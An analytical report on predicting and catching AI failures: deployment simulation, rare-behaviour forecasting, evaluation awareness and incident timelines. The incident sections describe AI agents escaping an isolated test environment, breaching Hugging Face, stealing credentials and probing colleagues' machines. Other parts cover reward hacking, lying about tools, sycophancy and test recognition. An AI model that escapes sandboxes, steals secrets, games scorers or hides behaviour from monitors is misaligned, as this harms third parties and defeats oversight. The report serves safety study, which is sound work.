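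According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, the signal appears only if some outside pressure wears down the system's stability much more slowly than the system recovers from small disturbances, and if people measure the system often enough and for long enough. They expect no slowing down if a random disturbance knocks a stable system into another state, if conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, or if a single shock such as a huge forest fire causes the shift. In some systems recovery even speeds up before the shift. When the signal appears, it suggests that stability is falling but not when the change will come. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in non-living systems the strength of the signal depends partly on the speed of the transition.

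False alarms are also common. A wetter and stormier climate can make a lake's condition vary more without bringing it closer to a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never reach a tipping point.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on honeybee colonies. Its mathematical models of colonies slowed down before collapse. The usual indicators all rose clearly in simulations with more than 27 years of data, but beekeepers need an answer within a season or so. Temperature records from real hives also showed the expected trends, but these hardly separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature separated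 them slightly better. A warning sign can be sound in theory and visible in the data but still not be much use for deciding what to do. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* reports a similar result for lakes.

A model's ability has no resting level to which it returns after a disturbance, so it is unclear what would slow down in an AI system. The release of a new model looks more like a shock than a gradual loss of stability. Training might be a closer match, but *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sudden change in grokking to random variation in the training updates, which eventually pushes the network out of a state where it was stuck. If that is right, grokking is a kind of shift that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect to happen without slowing down first. Nobody appears to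 have shown critical slowing down before a large AI model acquired a dangerous ability.

### Trends and what happened next

Companies and governments mostly plan with a cruder method, extending the trend of past results. Recent AI progress has often been faster than such trends predicted. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and later every 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reported that newer models had exceeded both trends. A bank that planned its defences using the first estimate would have expected the length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, while the second implies almost sixfold growth.

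Expert judgement has had the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent test results suggest that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Developers could plan for faster progress than experts expect, but past errors do not show how much faster.

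A single ability can improve even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the same standard software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% that same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, which shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. The July result gave about six weeks' warning that models could make substantial progress on the test, but someone who tested only in March and September would have missed it.

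Over the same period, a broader measure stayed close to its trend. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. It was 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026, so extending the trend would have predicted the later score to within a point or two. However, Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

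An index that combines many abilities can rise smoothly even when one of them jumps. If one of 40 test scores rises by 60 points while the others stay the same, the average rises by only 1.5. Epoch's calculation is more elaborate than a simple average, but any broad index has this weakness. Such an index may be a good guide to how useful models will generally be next year, but a poor guide to whether the next model can break into a power company's network. To forecast dangerous abilities, developers need a separate indicator for each one, which they can create only for abilities they have already thought of.

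Even a good indicator can stop working as models improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. A test cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the test's hardest tasks, so METR's measurements became less precise for the longest tasks, which give an AI the most time to do damage unnoticed.

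METR can write longer tasks, but people may need days or weeks to complete each one to measure how long it takes. If models' time horizons keep doubling, making the longest tasks twice as long gives METR only one more doubling time before the horizons exceed them again.

### What a delay costs

Growth in the time horizon also gives a rough idea of how quickly a lesson from deployment can become outdated. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months and developers take $L$ months to turn a failure into a working safeguard, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of

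$$2^{L/D}.$$

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of models' task horizons at roughly four months. At that rate, a lesson that takes six months to apply will be applied to a model with a horizon about 2.8 times as long as that of the model it came from. If the first model could do 16-hour tasks, the later one could do tasks of about 45 hours, which is more than a working week. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which makes the factor about four. METR later made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but even a 20% reduction offsets only about a month's growth.

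| Time to apply the lesson | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 17 times |

Some lessons from earlier deployments still apply when a model can work for longer. A blocked network connection is still blocked when the model can work for a week. A monitor that reviews whole sessions is harder to keep effective, because it has several times as much activity to check and a harmful plan can be spread over many more steps. If its designers tested it only on the earlier model's sessions, they do not know how well it will work on longer ones.

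The median time between changes of lead on Epoch's index has been about seven weeks. In the six months a developer spends applying a lesson, the lead might change three or four times, and the new leading model may come from a company that never heard about the original failure. A forecast can let developers start on the safeguard earlier, but only if it identifies which ability is coming and they begin work before they are sure.

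## Experiments that predict a model's behaviour before release

Developers need to know what a new model can do and how often it will misbehave when people use it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating the rate of misbehaviour before release, called deployment simulation. The new model responds to conversations that people had with an older one. If developers find a failure this way, they can correct it before it happens to any user.

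### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another AI model grades the replies for each known kind, and the share it marks as bad is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

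Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train time, and it made one up. The researchers would delete that answer, give the rest of the conversation to GPT-5.4 and see whether it also made up a time.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat.

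GPT-5.4 was the strictest test, because the researchers analysed the earlier releases only in retrospect. They registered forecasts for it in early March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, so the final forecasts came too late to inform its release, but the researchers could not have fitted them to the results.

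### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older tests use prompts that led previous models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these tests and the simulation predicted whether harmful content would become more or less common. In 13 cases over three releases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the older tests did so in seven (54%).

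Three of the older tests' six misses were ties in which the tests found no extremist content from either model. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four and the older tests in two. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16. The simulation was probably better, but there were few cases.

The sizes of the forecasts were often close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how widely the accuracy varied:

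| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

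The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast that assumed the new model would behave like the old one would have missed this increase.

Over all 20 behaviours, however, the simulation did no better than that assumption. It was more accurate for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. The statistical test gave $p = 0.66$, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three. The result was $p = 0.20$ before the researchers corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, so a single common behaviour can change the comparison considerably.

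Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight. A forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate, but forecasts this accurate would give only weak support for approving a release.

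### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

Williams and colleagues ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release. This was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so the audit had no known misses. But they already knew about calculator hacking, and it was fairly common, so we can't infer much from this one success about how often the audit would miss something rarer or harder to recognise.

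Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. On those assumptions, they could rule out with 95% confidence any new kind that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. A service that gives a million replies a day could still have about 28 such failures daily. The first assumption is hard to check, because the audit would miss any behaviour it cannot recognise, both before and after release.

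The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The problem tripled, though a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected it to almost disappear.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own later users. Write $r(X)$ for the real rate of a behaviour in model $X$, and $r(X \to Y)$ for its rate when $X$ answers conversations that people had with model $Y$. The gap between forecast and reality then splits into two factors:

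$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X \to Y)} = \frac{r(X)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X \to Y)}.$$

The first factor measures how much the simulation differs from the real product, and the second measures how much the conversations have changed. Most of the largest errors came from the first factor. If the simulation had copied the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect they generated replies with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

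This makes the method more promising than the calculator-hacking forecast suggests. But the second factor was small between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, whose users probably asked for much the same things. It could be far larger after a capability jump.

### Tests that models recognise

Realistic conversations also help with evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better than it would in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

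Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of GPT-5.2's work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

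A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for such thoughts. In tests for scheming, 26.8% of runs included a mention of its alignment being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Broader reasoning about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

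All three measures were slightly lower in simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives a likely reason for part of the difference. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and this happens less often in a simple simulation.

The results apply to GPT-5.2, and newer models may notice more often that they are being tested. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it puts less of its thinking into words. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

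This strengthens the case for realistic simulation, but also shows how it could fail. A more capable model might notice, for example, that it would not have written the earlier replies in a conversation. The graders also read the model's reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty, such as stating something as fact after privately doubting it. If models reveal less of their reasoning, forecasts of such dishonesty will become less reliable, and so will the later measurements meant to check them.

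### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from samples in which nothing had gone wrong.

Jones and colleagues used the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal almost every time but occasionally a dangerous answer. They call the chance of the dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability. Two questions may both get a refusal on the first try even though this probability is one in 1,000 for one and one in a billion for the other. If developers measure these probabilities, they can see how close each question came to causing a failure.

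Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the most dangerous questions, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample, then use the formula to predict the worst question in a much larger one.

For example, suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-3}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-2}$. Even the worst of 1,000 questions would then get a safe answer about 99 times out of 100. But the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2, with ten times as many questions. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it reaches about −0.89 at 100,000 questions, and the worst of them would have an elicitation probability of about $10^{-0.89}$, or 13%.

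Tests of the method used questions designed to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 questions were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. This is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample.

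For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken far more computation. They also kept the kind of question the same and changed only the number of questions. The method can therefore help a developer who is moving from a small trial to a mass release, but it does not predict what will happen when people start using a model differently. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use, which could give early warning because it can rise before a harmful answer appears.

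Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure such probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change by weighting each answer. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counted for a thousandth as much. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

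The same study shows that judging a model by one reply per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Harmless-looking changes of wording mattered just as much. When a different AI reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4, also a small model, would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A deployment simulation that tries each old conversation once could easily miss such a danger. Angell and colleagues could predict the worst risk among reworded questions they had held back, but those questions came from the same set of requests. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only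 on single questions to small models.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves in extreme ways, using only its replies. The researchers start with artificial prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and search for similar prompts that produce something worse. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, the final group represents about one in 1,000 of the original prompts. With as few as 200 replies, they could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long answers. They warn that, because the prompts are artificial, their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The figures are better suited to comparing models.

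### When the new model can do more

All the forecasts from old conversations leave out requests that people will make only once a model can handle them. Let $s$ be the share of such requests after release. The overall failure rate is then

$$r = (1-s)\,r_{\text{old}} + s\,r_{\text{new}},$$

where $r_{\text{old}}$ is the failure rate on familiar requests and $r_{\text{new}}$ the rate on new ones. Deployment simulation estimates only $r_{\text{old}}$.

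Suppose the method correctly predicts one failure in 100,000 familiar requests, but the model fails once in 1,000 new ones. If 1% of requests are new, the overall failure rate is about twice the forecast. If 10% are new, it is about 11 times the forecast. Simulating more old conversations would make the estimate of $r_{\text{old}}$ more precise but would not reveal the higher failure rate on new requests. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what models can do.

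For ordinary chat, old conversations seem to stay useful for a surprisingly long time. The researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. So a tendency to invent facts or lie about tools may show up even when the requests are years old. But the researchers only looked at single replies in a chat, where a much more capable model has little opportunity to do anything new.

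Long autonomous work is harder to simulate because an AI agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that developers are trying to predict. For a test on about 120,000 of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI gave this simulator the record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services.

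At first, another model comparing a real record with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra material, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Simulated GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at rates similar to the real GPT-5.4's on such tasks. The researchers then forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour but do not report how those forecasts compared with its real use.

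OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its safety report on GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal use. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good news if Astra behaves the same way on the longer, harder tasks that people will give a more capable model.

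A trial with simulated tools avoids much of the danger of a real pilot, as long as the model cannot get out of the simulation. But the simulator becomes less accurate as the new model departs from what the old model did, because it has to generate more of what happens next without help from the original record. For example, records of earlier models' work would not have shown what OpenAI's long-running internal model could reach once it got out of its sandbox.

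## Incident reports: which signals came, and how long the response took

A simulation can estimate how often a model will misbehave, but not whether people will notice a real failure and stop it in time. Incident reports give some evidence of this because they record who saw the first signal, when someone acted on it and what they could still undo. The three fullest accounts are about OpenAI and come largely from the company itself, though Hugging Face and outside investigators have also published parts of the third.

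### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed too readily with users, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

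The first signal came before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They worried more about its tone, though, and did not name sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy. The tests that OpenAI did run looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI chose to release the update based on these results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

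The trial was badly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the model in the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, so sycophancy could improve a model's results. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have made the problem easier to see.

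OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The feedback latency was about five days, including three for detection. OpenAI restored the old version first and studied the causes afterwards.

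Users helped make the fault obvious. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, reports 500 million weekly users, so even a small share of them could produce many complaints. A fault that affected fewer people, or that people could not see in their own conversations, would have taken longer to find.

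The rollback restored the old model but could not reverse decisions people had made with encouragement from the new model's responses, and nobody seems to have counted those decisions.

Deployment showed OpenAI how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and could hardly have learned in a laboratory. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back future models based on testers' judgement, even when the measurements looked good.

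### The long-running internal model

OpenAI presents its long-running model of 2026 as a success for iterative deployment, because limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed and the company paused access to address them. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

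That judgement is open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, and tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines. Neither case caused harm, but the same behaviour might have done damage elsewhere.

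When OpenAI published its account on 20 July, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the "several weeks" since restoring access. The account does not give the date of the first failure or the length of the pause, so outsiders cannot calculate the feedback latency.

The model's unauthorised public post was harder to take back. OpenAI closed it quickly, but six successive record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the task. Within a short time, Opus had found the post and built on its method. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained stolen passwords.

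An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this hurt its own research. Mowshowitz agreed that the pause was good news, but worried that it was unusual enough to be news. He also warned that developers who respond to each new problem by patching only that problem are "sitting on a time bomb". The events leading up to the Hugging Face breach illustrate this danger.

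### Six weeks of signals before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. An agent here is a copy of a model that works on a task with its own tools. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but an unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, carried out most of it.

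The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lists several signals that came before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices around the same time | None that stopped the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
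| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and responders find that someone has taken control of it | OpenAI shuts down the service, makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None, because nobody notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin to stop the test about five and a half hours later |

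The alert of 27 June came within about a day of the agents first taking control of the internal service. Responders identified the test responsible and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages. Detection and much of the diagnosis went well, but the response failed when staff decided what to do next. They could have stopped the test two weeks before the breach and kept it stopped until they understood the behaviour.

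The people who could have connected the signals did not have all of them. A team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, and responders saw it again in June, but after the July outage the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Bloomberg reporters Metz and Stone write that OpenAI could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

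The decision in June looks worse in hindsight. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert during one may mean only that the test is working. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises what four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters. They said the company often ran several evaluations at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained several inaccuracies but gave no examples.

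The repairs of early July closed the routes that responders had found, but agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. They still had the same reason to look for one, since agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from this group. The longer OpenAI let agents work on impossible tasks, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

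While staff repaired individual faults, training was strengthening the tendency that produced them. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by using off-limits parts of the system, and that they probed those parts more often as training went on. It had also trained the research model during a period when agents could still reach the message board and the internet.

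OpenAI had three chances to learn from near misses before the breach. Its staff noticed something each time but made no change that prevented the next failure.

### The breach and OpenAI's discovery of its own role

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Twenty-six minutes later, they had shared working Hugging Face credentials on their message board. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several parts.

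Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that nobody raised their severity or combined them at the time. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access and about 58 hours after the first data had left. The agents had taken many of the credentials on the first day.

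Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, almost six days after the breach ended. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and taken full control of one of the machines they were running on.

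On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already revoked two because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

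Stopping the research model completely took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Even a developer with full control of its own computers may not immediately know where every copy is.

Hugging Face could undo much of the damage by replacing credentials, rebuilding machines and closing the flaws. According to its detailed account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and replacing credentials could not erase those copies.

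About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators still disagree about why. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the answers they needed, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, moving the solutions somewhere safer would not remove the agents' main motive.

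Their investigation is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it covers only part of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. They had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and from reporters' unnamed sources.

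### Other incidents and how the times compare

Several other cases were also discovered late, though fewer of their dates are known. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal, part of the US government's health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, and the earliest of the tests took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google has had test incidents too, but Google's and Meta's response times are unknown.

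In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. People directed the campaign, so it was a case of misuse rather than of a model exceeding its instructions. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. Banning an account ends the attacker's access to the model but does not recover stolen information.

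The table measures each time from the first known occurrence of the failure:

| Case | Time to detection | Time to stop | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | 4 days until rollback began, 5 until it finished | 5 days |
| Long-running model's public post | unknown | "quickly" | at least 10 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' internet access on 26 May | about the same day | 40 days, and then only briefly | 71 days |
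| Hugging Face breach, response by Hugging Face | at most 2.5 days | about 2.5 days | 5 days |
| Hugging Face breach, response by OpenAI | 9 days | 8.5 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal access | about 2 months | unknown | about 3 months, to the government |
| Anthropic's test breaches | unknown | unknown | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's and Meta's test incidents | unknown | unknown | unknown |
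| Espionage campaign using Claude | unknown | unknown | unknown (about 2 months after detection) |

OpenAI stopped the test in response to the attack on its own systems, half a day before it discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach. The disclosure time for the events of 26 May ends with OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

Among the cases where the users were the public, GPT-4o's fault was discovered fastest. The faults that took longer to discover mostly involved agents working where few people were watching, and the people affected often did not know that an AI company was involved. This weakens the argument that internal use is safer because the company can watch it closely, since in these cases the company often did not.

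### The alarm that came in 15 minutes

OpenAI says its response has since become much faster. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to The Tribune, OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today adds that the team could investigate while training was still under way. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, which the next section discusses.

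This is the best evidence that the company learned from July, because it happened in real use and staff could not have known when the failure would happen. But it is one case, and the published figures cover detection and the start of review, not the time until the model lost its access.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded July events with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that these monitors were not running during the July test and that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

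OpenAI ran the replay itself after studying the incident in detail, so it knew which behaviour to look for and had good reason to build monitors that would catch it. A good result shows that the new system can probably detect a repeat of the July incident, but not how well it would detect a different kind of failure. The figures also leave out false alarms, which matter because staff dismissed a correct alert on 27 June.

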